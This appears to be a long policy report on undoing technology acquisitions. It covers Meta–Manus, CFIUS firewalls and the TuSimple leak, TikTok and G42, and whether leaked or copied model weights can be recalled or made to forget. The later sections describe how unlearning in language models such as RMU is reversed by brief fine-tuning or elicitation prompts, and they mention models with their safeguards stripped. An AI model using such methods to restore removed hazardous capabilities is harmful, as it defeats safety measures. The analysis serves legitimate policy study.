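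The other reading starts from what a government could realistically expect. Beijing could not search Meta's servers in California, and it presumably knew this in April. But even if nobody erased anything, it could keep a talented team from becoming a permanent part of an American company and make the next team think twice.

The order did well on the first of these aims. The founders run Manus, investors including Tencent have put in new money, and in October Manus announced a partnership with OPPO, a Chinese phone maker. Meta will not own any improvements the team makes from now on. This matters more than it did with HieFo, because Meta had owned Manus for a shorter time and agent software goes out of date so fast. Manus has also kept its international business. According to the Hong Kong report, regulators had assured it that its operations would not suffer once it had separated from Meta.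 A harsher order might have driven the founders to resign, which would have left no team to keep.

Deterrence is harder to judge, because companies don't announce the deals they decide not to propose, but there are a few signs of it. Manus, the company that had tried hardest to leave China, has itself talked of a joint venture incorporated there. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, quoted by China Money Network, read the case as a signal that Beijing would no longer tolerate companies getting around its rules by moving to Singapore. The practice is common enough to have a name, "Singapore-washing". Fortune gives TikTok and the clothing retailer Shein as earlier examples of Chinese companies that set up in Singapore to ease regulatory pressure, without much success.

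The government has since made the threat to individuals more explicit. Under border rules in force since 15 September 2026, it can stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). A founder considering a foreign buyer now has to weigh this as well as the risk of losing the sale. In October, officials also proposed export controls on AI technology. These measures followed the Manus order but were not necessarily a result of it. A start-up that stays at home this year may be responding to the order, the border rules and the proposed controls together, so it is difficult to say how much of the deterrence came from the order alone.

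There is less evidence about American investment. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* calls the block a blow to further investment between China and the United States, but this is more a forecast than a finding. Benchmark's absence from the buyback might mean that American investors have become wary of Chinese-founded AI companies, or that Benchmark had already taken its profit and saw no reason to give it back. AsiaOne places the April order within a wider tightening of China's scrutiny of American investment in such companies, but one investor's absence is weak evidence of a wider change among American investors.

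Deterrence could also backfire. The founders of Manus got into trouble because they built their product in China before leaving. An ambitious engineer might conclude that it is safer to leave before starting a company, when there is no product to review or deal to undo. Beijing would then lose the whole company instead of recovering one after eight months. No evidence yet shows that this is happening on any scale, and it would take years to become visible, but it is a serious risk to weigh against whatever deterrence the order achieves.

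Foreign buyers may adapt too. Meta connected Manus to its systems and then had to disconnect it under an order it could not appeal to any American court. A more cautious buyer could keep an acquisition separate from the start, with its own servers and staff, until every government that might object has decided whether to do so. The buyer would benefit less from the purchase in the meantime, but it would have less to undo if a government ordered the deal reversed.

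## Do firewalls and mitigation agreements keep know-how from moving?

A buyer that voluntarily keeps an acquisition separate can end the separation whenever it becomes inconvenient, but a mitigation agreement makes separation a legal duty and lets officials check compliance. Most such agreements rely on a *firewall*, the technical and organisational barriers that keep one company's staff and systems away from another's information. Meta put up such barriers against Manus only after Beijing had ordered the deal undone. CFIUS often asks for them as a condition of letting a deal stand, at which point there should be much less to recover.

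### What the companies promise

Some of the terms CFIUS used in mitigation agreements in 2025 control information directly. They bar the American business from passing certain trade secrets or technical information to its foreign owner, require it to keep its computer network separate, or allow only authorised people to use particular systems or enter particular buildings. Other terms limit contact between people, for example by restricting communications with the investor or requiring approval before foreign nationals visit.

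The remaining terms mostly concern who is in charge. The company may have to appoint a government-approved security officer or director, set up a security committee, or transfer the foreign owner's votes to a trustee. It may also have to accept an outside monitor and independent audits.

CFIUS has a strong position in negotiations because the law lets it impose terms as well as agree to them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice’s First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* explains. A November 2024 rule also lets CFIUS give companies as little as three business days to respond to its proposals, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. In that time, a company could easily accept a definition of "protected technology" before its engineers have worked out which files it covers.

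| Term | What a monitor can check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on sharing technical information | Emails, file transfers, repository logs | Spoken explanations, and anything outside the definition |
| Separate networks | Accounts and connections | Copies that people made before the separation |
| Authorised persons only | Access lists and door records | What an authorised person repeats to others |
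| Approved visits and communications | Who met whom, and when | Most of what they talked about |
| Security officer and committee | Whether the posts are filled and the committee meets | Anything, if the owners remove these people |
| Independent audits | Records and systems on the day | Earlier transfers that left no record |

### Who checks, and what happens after a breach

Since 2019, Treasury and at least one other agency have monitored every new mitigation agreement. Much of what they know comes from the company, which must send periodic reports and disclose its own suspected violations. Officials can also visit to interview senior executives and ordinary staff, inspect records, and test whether the locks and log-ins keep out unauthorized people.

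In 2025 CFIUS adopted mitigation measures for 25 notices, about 12 percent of those filed. It cleared 15 of these deals under agreements. Most of the other measures applied to deals that the companies were abandoning or that CFIUS was still reviewing. By the end of the year officials were monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, and had made 40 site visits, down from 79 in 2024. Even if every visit went to a different company, a company could expect one only about every six years, so an engineer tempted to break the rules would not have much reason to fear one. Gaps in government funding left the agencies short of staff in 2025, which may explain the drop in visits, and auditors and outside monitors do some of the same work.

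CFIUS penalties have grown, though the newest ones on its enforcement page date from 2024. The largest was $60 million against T-Mobile, which had signed a mitigation agreement when it merged with Sprint. CFIUS concluded that T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021 and had not reported some of the incidents promptly.

In another case from 2024, the firewall was flawed from the start. The companies had agreed to move certain sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when an acquisition closed, but they did not do it properly. CFIUS found that the foreign buyer could have gained access to those assets. The parties agreed to pay $18 million, some of which CFIUS could waive, and the buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary.

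When CFIUS decides against a fine, it may send a letter recording the breach. Its published examples include a company that failed to keep protected information on a separate network, one that failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property, and one that transferred assets to a company under foreign control despite an order. Such letters usually go to companies whose first, accidental breach did no harm and had little potential to do any. That standard is reasonable for a misplaced form but harder to apply to technical knowledge, because nobody can easily tell what someone did with a design after seeing it.

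### TuSimple's six months

TuSimple, a San Diego company founded in 2015, developed self-driving software for long-haul trucks. It had a large operation in China, and when it went public in April 2021, an affiliate of the Chinese internet company Sina held 20 percent of its shares. That stake drew CFIUS's attention, according to FreightWaves' *US takes limited oversight of TuSimple as foreign investment probe ends*.

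Bloomberg News' *TuSimple Agrees to US Oversight, Concluding Probe* describes the main terms of the agreement TuSimple reached with the US government in February 2022. The company would limit access to certain data and keep the source code and algorithms for its self-driving trucks from its China division. It would appoint a security officer and a security director, and a new government security committee would report to CFIUS. Two directors connected to Sina would leave the board, and Sina would not raise its stake, though it did not have to sell. Jim Mullen, TuSimple's chief legal officer, was pleased that "operationally, we can continue to develop the technology internationally".

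Within a week, TuSimple's engineers were sending technical material to Foton, a truck maker that belongs to the Chinese state-owned group BAIC. The Wall Street Journal reported this in May 2025 from internal documents, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *EV Startup Promised To Cut China Ties* summarises its findings. The engineers sent American test data, hardware schematics, brake specifications, steering-control details and chip requirements. "[Foton] wants a lot of details," one engineer told colleagues in a chat. Some files came from TuSimple's work with Navistar, an American truck manufacturer. Somebody had translated the material into Mandarin.

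The Journal reported that the sharing continued until the agreement's compliance deadline, six months after TuSimple signed it, and did not count as a breach. CFIUS officials visited the company's Arizona offices and found nothing conclusive. They at first believed TuSimple was complying, and referred the case to the Justice Department later, as evidence mounted.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Saga of Chinese Trucking Firm Exposes US National Security Gaps* (2025), Charles Chao, one of the two departing directors, had dinner with TuSimple's American managers in June 2022 and showed them a marketing video of a self-driving truck from Hydron, a second venture that his company was backing. Mo Chen, one of TuSimple's co-founders, had started Hydron.

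That autumn TuSimple's board fired the other co-founder, Xiaodi Hou, accusing him of not being transparent about dealings with Hydron, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple denies report of push for espionage investigation*. In November the directors lost their seats, and shareholders later alleged in court that Chen and Hou had removed everyone on the board except Hou. The security director's post fell vacant and the government security committee stopped functioning, so the people meant to watch for leaks on CFIUS's behalf were gone.

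The penalty was for those vacancies. Hawley (2025), a US senator who asked the Justice Department to investigate TuSimple, put the settlement at $6 million. CFIUS's enforcement page describes a 2024 case against an unnamed company that matches TuSimple's in every detail except the sum, $8.5 million. It is very probably the same case, but the difference is unexplained. The settlement also closed an investigation into whether the company had transferred intellectual property to third parties in breach of the agreement. CFIUS did not announce whether it had, and TuSimple admitted no fault, according to Self Drive News' *TuSimple Reaches Agreement on CFIUS Investigation*.

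Hou, who now runs another self-driving truck company, Bot Auto, told the Journal that no protected US data "was ever shared with anyone". TuSimple had earlier looked into Hydron's part-time hiring of TuSimple employees and maintained that they had not passed on proprietary technology (Transport Topics' *TuSimple Says It Didn’t Share Tech With China-Linked Hydron*). Hou's denial and the Journal's documents may both be accurate, because brake specifications sent to Foton before the deadline might not count as "protected" if the word covers only what the agreement restricted at the time.

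### What a court could add

Two TuSimple shareholders, Norman and Judith Wilhoite, sued in December 2023 to stop the company's trade secrets from going to Hydron. They claimed that TuSimple's leaders had given Hydron the secrets without proper payment. In January 2024 a federal judge in California issued a temporary order restricting the transfer of TuSimple's American trade secrets to Hydron and to TuSimple's own Chinese business.

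The judge also gave TuSimple until 6 February to produce documents showing where its trade secrets were and which of them Hydron had received. The shareholders then sought records held by TuSimple's subsidiaries in China. A magistrate judge ordered the company to hand them over, but TuSimple challenged the order, and the challenge was still pending when the two sides settled.

The temporary order expired on 15 September 2024. Under the *Stipulation of Settlement* (2024), TuSimple was to receive $42.5 million in cash, about seven times the fine Hawley mentioned, and the defendants denied all wrongdoing. The money might compensate the company for lost secrets but could not recover them. The shareholders' lawyers listed the difficulty of getting evidence from China among their reasons for settling.

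TuSimple had already closed its American operations in 2023 and auctioned its trucks. The Journal reported that engineers in Beijing were still using and changing code from the San Diego offices.

### Why the firewall leaked

The six-month grace period probably did the most damage, because a long deadline lets everyone involved know when they need to finish copying. A company does need time to separate networks and write access rules, and it would immediately breach an agreement that required all of this overnight. But CFIUS could have frozen transfers to outside companies on the day of signing and allowed exceptions where the business needed them. It uses interim measures in other cases, as it did with HieFo.

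The definition of what to protect was a separate weakness. Besides the source code and algorithms that an agreement would obviously cover, a truck maker that wants to build a self-driving truck has to know how quickly the brakes must respond to the computer, how the steering should take commands and what chips the system needs. An agreement that covers an AI company's model weights and source code could have the same gap, because an engineer might still feel free to describe which mix of training data worked best. But a definition broad enough to include everything useful would leave the two halves of the company hardly able to work together.

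TuSimple's monitors missed the leak only partly because know-how moves through conversation. Much of what went to Foton was in files, and the engineers discussed it in writing. If officials had had access to those messages and people who could read both languages, they might have found the transfers within weeks. Hydron's part-time staff are harder to monitor, because no log records which lessons an engineer takes from one employer to the other.

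Monitoring also depended on people whom the shareholders could dismiss. CFIUS uses trustees and proxy arrangements to prevent this, but TuSimple's agreement apparently left the founders with too much voting power.

### TikTok's algorithm

In 2022, ByteDance, the Chinese company that created the video app TikTok, offered CFIUS an unusually elaborate firewall agreement to avoid a sale. A separate American subsidiary would hold US users' data on servers run by the software company Oracle, which would also inspect TikTok's source code. The US government decided that it could not verify compliance. In court filings in 2024, it put the source code at two billion lines and cited Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years. ByteDance's engineers would have kept changing the code during that time.

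Congress required a sale that year and barred the new owner from cooperating with ByteDance on running the *recommendation algorithm*, the system that chooses which videos each person sees. But China had put this kind of technology on its export-control list in 2020, so ByteDance needed the Chinese government's approval to hand the algorithm over.

The resulting joint venture closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, each took 15 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. The joint venture is responsible for retraining the algorithm on American users' data, and the algorithm runs in Oracle's US cloud. Chinese officials had described the framework as a licence, under which ByteDance would still own the technology. ByteDance also kept control of TikTok's American advertising and online shopping businesses.

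Retraining changes what the algorithm has learned about its users, but the design is still ByteDance's, and retraining doesn't give the American engineers the experience of the people who built it. If the joint venture relies on ByteDance for improvements, the two companies have to keep talking, which is what Congress wanted to prevent. Otherwise, its copy will gradually fall behind unless its own engineers are good enough to develop it. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, had raised this sort of objection to a licence before the deal closed.

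This was a fairly good outcome for ByteDance, which gave up control of the American app but kept the technology. The firewall may well keep American data away from Beijing, which was the main worry in Washington. Whether it also ends ByteDance's influence over the algorithm depends on technical work that outsiders cannot see.

### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft's arrangement with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, starts from a better position because Microsoft owns the technology and doesn't have to hand it over. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed a binding assurance agreement developed with the American and Emirati governments. G42 had been under American pressure over its ties to China and was removing Huawei equipment.

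The US government's leverage over the deal came from export licences for the chips. CFIUS was not the main authority, because Microsoft was buying into a foreign company, G42. As a customer of Microsoft's cloud, G42 would run its applications on advanced models without having the model files. If G42 broke the rules, Microsoft could cut off its access. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company could also seek financial penalties through arbitration in London.

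Smith acknowledged that going further and placing valuable weights in the Gulf would be difficult. In the same May 2024 interview, he discussed a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of a data centre with tight limits on who may enter. Such a vault is needed because a model's weights are exposed while the chips are using them, unless secure hardware can protect them.

The arrangement has since grown. By November 2025 Microsoft had US licences to ship chips equivalent to more than 80,000 of Nvidia's older A100s to the United Arab Emirates, and was using its chips there to offer OpenAI's, Anthropic's and its own models. It also announced 200 megawatts of new data-centre capacity with G42, through G42's subsidiary Khazna.

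This firewall is easier to enforce than TuSimple's. Microsoft's administrators control the servers, and G42's engineers don't need to see the weights to do their work, so any request for them would be suspicious. G42 could still use the models for distillation, and its staff will learn how to build and run large data centres. The data centres are also in another country, where Microsoft's control of its equipment ultimately depends on the local government. But if relations broke down, Microsoft could end G42's use of its models by closing an account, whereas nobody could stop Foton's engineers from using what they had learned.

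### Are the agreements worth having?

The Wall Street Journal's *How Self-Driving Truck Startup TuSimple Siphoned Trade Secrets to China* (2025), a podcast about its investigation, presented the TuSimple case as an example of Washington failing to keep critical technology in the country. Hawley asked the Attorney General whether mitigation agreements were adequate at all for high-risk companies with Chinese ties. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the Trump administration judged monitoring agreements inadequate, partly because of TuSimple, and pushed for more outright blocks.

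The administration had already changed its policy three months before the Journal's report. In the America First Investment Policy, issued on 21 February 2025, the White House promised to stop using complex, open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from "foreign adversary" countries such as China. It said agreements should consist of "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time". Paul, Weiss' *2025 Year in Review* describes the new approach as "streamlined, time-bound mitigation".

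The figures do not yet show a sharp break. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) reports that the share of notices with mitigation held at 12 percent for a second year, while companies abandoned more deals over national security. That share includes measures for abandoned and prohibited deals, so it could stay level even if clearances with conditions became rarer. CFIUS ended 23 agreements and sets of conditions in 2025, more than the number of deals it cleared under new ones. But its list of terms from that year still includes continuing duties such as annual reports, security officers and independent audits.

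There is a good case for keeping such duties. A company can finish moving a database to an American server, and an inspector can confirm it. But the company has to keep an owner's engineers from learning a method indefinitely, because they could ask about it next month or next year. If officials won't monitor a company for that long, they may have to choose between blocking a deal like TuSimple's and accepting that the know-how will move.

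Blocking deals has drawbacks too, including the loss of foreign investment. Heifetz and Grotto, in *CFIUS and America First Investment*, estimate that more than 10,000 deals a year are open to CFIUS review. Most raise no concern, and for some of the others an agreement lets the American business take the foreign money while keeping its most sensitive work out of the investor's reach. T-Mobile's merger went ahead under such an agreement, and although the company later paid a large fine, few people would argue that CFIUS should have blocked the merger. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official responsible for CFIUS, told Congress that identifying and mitigating risks remained its main objective, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Key Takeaways from House Subcommittee Hearing on CFIUS* (2026).

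TuSimple is also a poor test of agreements in general. CFIUS imposed a barrier between American and Chinese engineers who already worked for the same founders, and gave the company six months to comply. A foreign investor that has never had access to a start-up's code is much easier to keep out, since its staff have no old copies, shared projects or habit of asking colleagues for help. Even then, someone has to check the barrier on the day the deal closes, as the $18 million case shows.

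Nobody can calculate from public evidence how often firewalls work, because outsiders hear only about the few agreements that end in fines, lawsuits or leaked documents. The rest may have gone well, or they may have had leaks that nobody noticed. There are so few site visits that it is hard to be confident officials know which.

A well-designed firewall will probably keep files from moving most of the time if it is in place before anyone on the other side has access. It is much less likely to contain know-how once two groups of engineers share a project. The best protection then is to limit how much they work together, but that also removes much of the reason for the deal.

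Congress seems to be losing patience with conditions, at least for vehicles. Webindia123's *US lawmakers reach bipartisan deal to block Chinese vehicles, technology* (2026) reports that in December 2026 leading members of both parties agreed on a bill to prohibit the import, manufacture and sale of internet-connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China. The ban would spare officials from monitoring such products one company at a time. But it is aimed at Chinese technology entering the United States, whereas TuSimple's engineers were sending American technology abroad.

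## Can copied model weights be recalled or disabled?

TuSimple's engineers spent months sending Foton the details it wanted, but a trained model can be copied in minutes. If a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A data-centre line that carries ten billion bits a second can move it in a little over 13 minutes. An office line with a tenth of that capacity needs a little over two hours. Models of about this size already exist. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists one with 952 billion parameters among the summer's releases on the company's site, the main place where developers share models for anyone to download.

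The recipient can also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, a technique called *quantization*. At four bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model takes up half a terabyte and transfers over the faster line in under seven minutes. Quantizing to this level usually causes a modest loss of quality.

Nobody can remotely switch off a copy of a model's weights, because the weights are only numbers, with no built-in way for the owner to reach them. An owner could ship them with software that checks for a valid licence, but anyone who has the bare weights file can run it with other software.

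### What an auditor can establish

Suppose a large company buys an AI start-up, and a regulator orders the company to delete the start-up's model and sends an auditor. The auditor can watch an administrator wipe a drive and then confirm that it is empty, but can't tell from this whether other drives hold copies, because copying a model leaves the original unchanged.

The auditor can also search the company's systems for the file's *hash*, a short code that a program computes from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so an exact copy is easy to find. But changing even one parameter changes the hash, so a quantized or slightly retrained copy would not match. The auditor would then have to compare the parameters themselves, or test whether a suspect model behaves too much like the start-up's. Both are feasible, but only if the company gives the auditor access to the suspect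 model.

Network records might reveal a large transfer out of the building, but a big technology company moves terabytes all day for ordinary reasons, and carrying the weights out on a portable drive leaves no network record. An auditor can catch a company that has kept a copy, but a clean audit shows only that there was no copy in the places the auditor looked. Beyond that, the regulator depends on employees who are willing to talk and on the company's fear of the consequences of signing a false statement.

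### Recalls that developers have tried

The earliest well-known attempt to recall model weights followed a leak. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central site that Meta could ask to remove the package. Other users put the model on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on Hugging Face.

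Meta could at least send takedown notices to those sites. On 20 March Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl, and GitHub removed 403 repositories, comprising the parent repository and everything derived from it. The repository's name suggests that it contained a tool for downloading the weights. If so, GitHub removed only copies of the tool, and the weights kept circulating elsewhere.

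In a June 2023 letter to Meta's chief executive, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley argued that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors" (US Senate, 2023). They were right about availability, but better models have since become free to download, so there is now little reason to look for the original LLaMA and less reason to worry about people who still have it.

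Microsoft acted much faster in April 2024, when its researchers deleted the language model WizardLM-2 a few hours after releasing it because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Android Authority found a link to more copies on WizardLM's Discord channel. DeepInfra's *WizardLM-2-7B* (2024) page offers the smaller version commercially, under a banner for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a much later model. Nothing suggests that WizardLM-2 was especially dangerous, so its spread probably did little harm, but a dangerous model could have spread just as easily in those few hours.

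In 2025 Microsoft tried again to withdraw a model, this time because people were misusing it. The model, VibeVoice, generates up to 90 minutes of realistic speech with as many as four speakers. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page, the company released it on 25 August and removed the code on 5 September, after discovering uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". A user had saved the code about two days before it disappeared, and republished it through PyPI, a public library of Python software. According to PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025) page, the same user backed up the larger model's weights, which Microsoft had deleted from Hugging Face. Within two days of the withdrawal, the user was also promising unofficial code for training the model further.

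Microsoft also had a weaker legal position than Meta. It had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and pass on the material. The *vibevoice-models* page on Hugging Face, for a later copy of the weights, notes that this licence remains in force. Meta had restricted LLaMA to approved researchers, so it could claim that everyone else was infringing its copyright.

The same thing happened in 2026 with Lens, a Microsoft image generator. The Decoder reported that Microsoft released it under the MIT licence. Microsoft later removed the base model from Hugging Face, but SceneWorks recovered the weights from another group's repackaged version, according to SceneWorks' *Lens (base)* page. SceneWorks then published its own editions, including a four-bit and an eight-bit quantized version. Searching for the hash of Microsoft's original file would not find either quantized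 version.

Advance warning makes a recall even less likely to work. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced a ban on image models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. It gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. 404 Media found that users organised on Discord to archive them and moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. TuSimple's engineers had used their six months in a similar way.

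If the aim was to stop everyone who had the file from using it, all these recalls failed. They may still have deterred casual users, and cautious companies avoid building on a withdrawn model. Casual users could be a large part of the problem with a speech generator that helps fraudsters impersonate people's relatives, so making the model harder to find could prevent some fraud. A recall would make almost no difference to a rival developer or a foreign intelligence service, which needs to find only one copy.

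Hosting sites also struggle to police the models they already host. Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the site had more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. In November 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five containing malicious code. Hugging Face disabled them after 2,428 downloads, but one copy was still available on another platform, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*.

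### How many copies are there?

Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that by August 2026, users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than three billion times in six months. Hugging Face's figures for 2026 were 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

These numbers don't measure how many people have a copy, because one user or automated system may download the same file hundreds of times. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used a stricter measure and counted 1.7 billion unique downloads for all the models on Hugging Face since the site began hosting them, far fewer than Alibaba's six-month figure would suggest. Even so, the true number of copies is surely enormous, and nobody has a list of who holds them.

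Many of the copies have been altered, because developers train Qwen models further on their own material and publish the results as *derivatives*. Alibaba says there are more than 300,000 of these. Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own site, in a report quoted by Constellation Research. The counts may differ because they cover different platforms. Over the first seven months of 2026, the number on Hugging Face grew by roughly 180 to 210 a day. A derivative usually keeps most of the original's capability, so a recall would have to include derivatives to take most of that capability out of circulation. That would mean finding more than a thousand new files every week.

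The developer's government would also have trouble making holders delete their copies. *The ATOM Report* (2026) shows Chinese open models overtaking American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and leading by more than 400 million in March 2026. If Beijing ordered Alibaba to withdraw a model, Alibaba could take down its official pages, but American companies that had the file would have no obligation to delete it.

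### When a regulator can make a company destroy a model

It is much easier to make a single company with a known address delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. Lawyers call this *algorithmic disgorgement*. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The FTC ordered the deletion of any algorithm that came "in whole or in part" from that data. Cambridge Analytica had already gone out of business, so the case did little to test whether such an order works.

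Everalbum was still operating when the FTC brought its case against the company in January 2021. It stored people's photos and had used some of them without proper permission to improve its facial recognition. The settlement gave it 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the illegally collected data. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote an FTC commissioner who called this "an important course correction", because the commission had previously let offenders keep technology that got much of its value from such data.

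In May 2023 the FTC sued an education technology company over children's privacy, and the proposed settlement required the company to delete any models it had built with the children's data. Another order, against Amazon's camera company, Ring, covered algorithms derived from videos that Ring had unlawfully reviewed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Experts told CyberScoop that such orders are effective because they impose significant costs on a company's business model.

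The phrase "in whole or in part" removes the need to trace what came from where, which was a problem for the other remedies. When Meta separated from Manus, somebody had to work out which parts of Meta's products, if any, came from Manus. Under an Everalbum-style order, the whole model must be deleted if the improper data contributed anything to it.

Everalbum also had little to gain by cheating. It needed customers for its facial recognition, and selling them a product based on a model it had sworn to destroy would have created witnesses and evidence. A secret copy is much less useful to such a company than to a military laboratory, which can use a model without telling anyone. The FTC could also take Everalbum to court in the United States if it broke the settlement. Deletion orders therefore probably work fairly well when the only holder is known, is within the regulator's legal reach,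 sells its products openly, and would lose more by being caught than it would gain by keeping the model.

A company that fully obeys an order to delete a model still keeps what it learned from building it. Everalbum's engineers would have known which designs worked, and they could have built a new facial-recognition model from photos they were entitled to use. The company continued under a new name, Paravision.

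The remedy's bluntness may also limit its use. A small company can rebuild a facial-recognition model, but a leading language model costs far more to replace, and a regulator might hesitate to destroy one over a tiny fraction of improper training data. The FTC seems to have become more reluctant to use the remedy at all. In 2026, Mark Meador, one of its commissioners, described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". Law360 reported that he ruled nothing out but wanted a remedy to "actually solve the problem". On the same day, the commission announced a settlement in which two dating-app companies agreed to stop practices it considered deceptive.

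Beijing was in a weaker position with Meta. Meta was one known holder with a lot to lose, but it is an American company, so Chinese officials would have needed an American agency or court to make it destroy a model on its servers in the United States. Washington seems very unlikely to help with that. A deletion order is more likely to work when the company that received the model is in the country that wants it destroyed, or in a friendly one.

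### Can a model forget what it absorbed?

The hypothetical buyer might also have trained its own flagship model on the start-up's data. Deleting every file that came from the start-up would not remove the data's influence on the flagship. The buyer would have to remove that influence from the flagship's weights, and no particular group of weights corresponds to it.

The thorough method is to train a new model from scratch without the start-up's material. If the developer leaves all of it out, the new model can't have learned anything from it. But for a large model, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes the cost as often prohibitive. The developer also has to know where the material went. If the old flagship wrote examples that the developer's engineers then used as training data, those examples may carry some of the start-up's influence into the new model.

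*Approximate unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain material, and takes less computation than full retraining. One well-known method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal representation of a chosen subject and is designed to leave the rest intact. Afterwards the model does badly on questions about that subject. It may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but no longer show it in its answers.

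To tell whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model or only concealed it, researchers can train the model a little more and test it again. The most recent evidence points strongly towards concealment. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, describes tests on models whose developers had used unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge. After unlearning with a method called RMU, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capability. Those examples could not have taught the model the subject again, so the knowledge must still have been there. The study behind these tests concluded that unlearning was about as easy to reverse as ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse certain requests without making it forget how to answer them.

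*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, from May 2026, cites an experiment by Deeb and Roger (2024), who divided the material into two parts and applied unlearning to both. They then retrained the model on one part and tested it on the other. If unlearning had erased everything, retraining on the first part should not have brought back facts that appear only in the second. Yet leading methods showed recovery rates above 88 percent.

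An honest company could bring the knowledge back by accident. The same paper cites a 2025 finding that further training on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. Developers often update their models, so a buyer that removed the start-up's influence in March and passed an inspection might unknowingly restore some of it with a routine update in May.

Newer methods may do better, and researchers now check more often whether the removed material comes back. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) tests its method for removing toxic language by retraining the models both on ten examples of the removed material and on a thousand examples of material they were supposed to keep. *KUDA* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Under a prompt designed to draw out removed knowledge, a model treated with RMU recovered so much that it scored higher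 than a model retrained without the material, while a model treated with KUDA resisted the prompt well. But KUDA's three robustness tests used prompts, statistical checks for traces of training data, and quantization, not the further training that so easily reversed the earlier methods.

Weak unlearning may still be useful to a company that runs its model on its own servers. Its customers can send questions but cannot retrain the weights, so unlearning would stop most of them from getting at a dangerous subject. In a forced reversal, however, the government is worried about the company that bought the model. That buyer has the weights, chips and engineers, and could undo the unlearning in private at any time. An auditor could retrain a copy of the buyer's model to see whether the knowledge returned. This could show that the unlearning had failed, but not that it had worked, because a different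 test might still bring the knowledge back.

These experiments also deal with an easier problem than the buyer's, because the researchers know exactly which facts they want the model to lose and can write questions about them. If records of the start-up's agents at work made the buyer's model generally better at planning, there is no list of facts to remove and no obvious test for whether the improvement has gone. Removing it might also damage planning skills that the model had learned elsewhere. A regulator that wants to be confident the improvement has gone should probably insist that the buyer retrain from scratch or go back to a version of its model saved before the purchase, if it kept one. Going back would be much cheaper, but the buyer would lose everything else it had added since.

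### Keeping the weights revocable

An owner can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the weights on its own servers, as Microsoft does with G42, and withdrawing access if it has to. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* notes that American policymakers find this option tempting.

Such a withdrawal can happen within a day. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using them, including people in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users that night. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

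Microsoft failed to recall WizardLM-2 even though it deleted the model within hours. Anthropic was able to withdraw its model because customers never had the weights. Anthropic also kept the weights, so it could restore the service when the government reversed its decision. A company that had obeyed an order to destroy its model could not do that. Officials can therefore justify suspending a hosted model on weaker evidence than they would need to order its deletion, but this also makes it tempting to suspend one carelessly. The June order, for example, cut off every American customer in order to exclude foreign ones.

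The customers kept the answers they had saved, and a developer among them could have used those for distillation. Rai observed in August that neither the suspension nor the controls on chips appeared to be slowing Chinese developers.

Some customers can't send their data to another company's servers, and some governments want the model inside their own borders. An owner could supply them with *encrypted weights on secure hardware*. The owner sends the encrypted file and keeps the key. Before the partner can run the model, a protected area of the partner's chip has to send the owner a signed report identifying the chip and its software. If the owner's server accepts the report, it sends the key to that protected area, which decrypts the weights and runs the model without showing them to the partner's staff. The owner can make each key expire after, say, a day, and end the arrangement by refusing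 to issue another.

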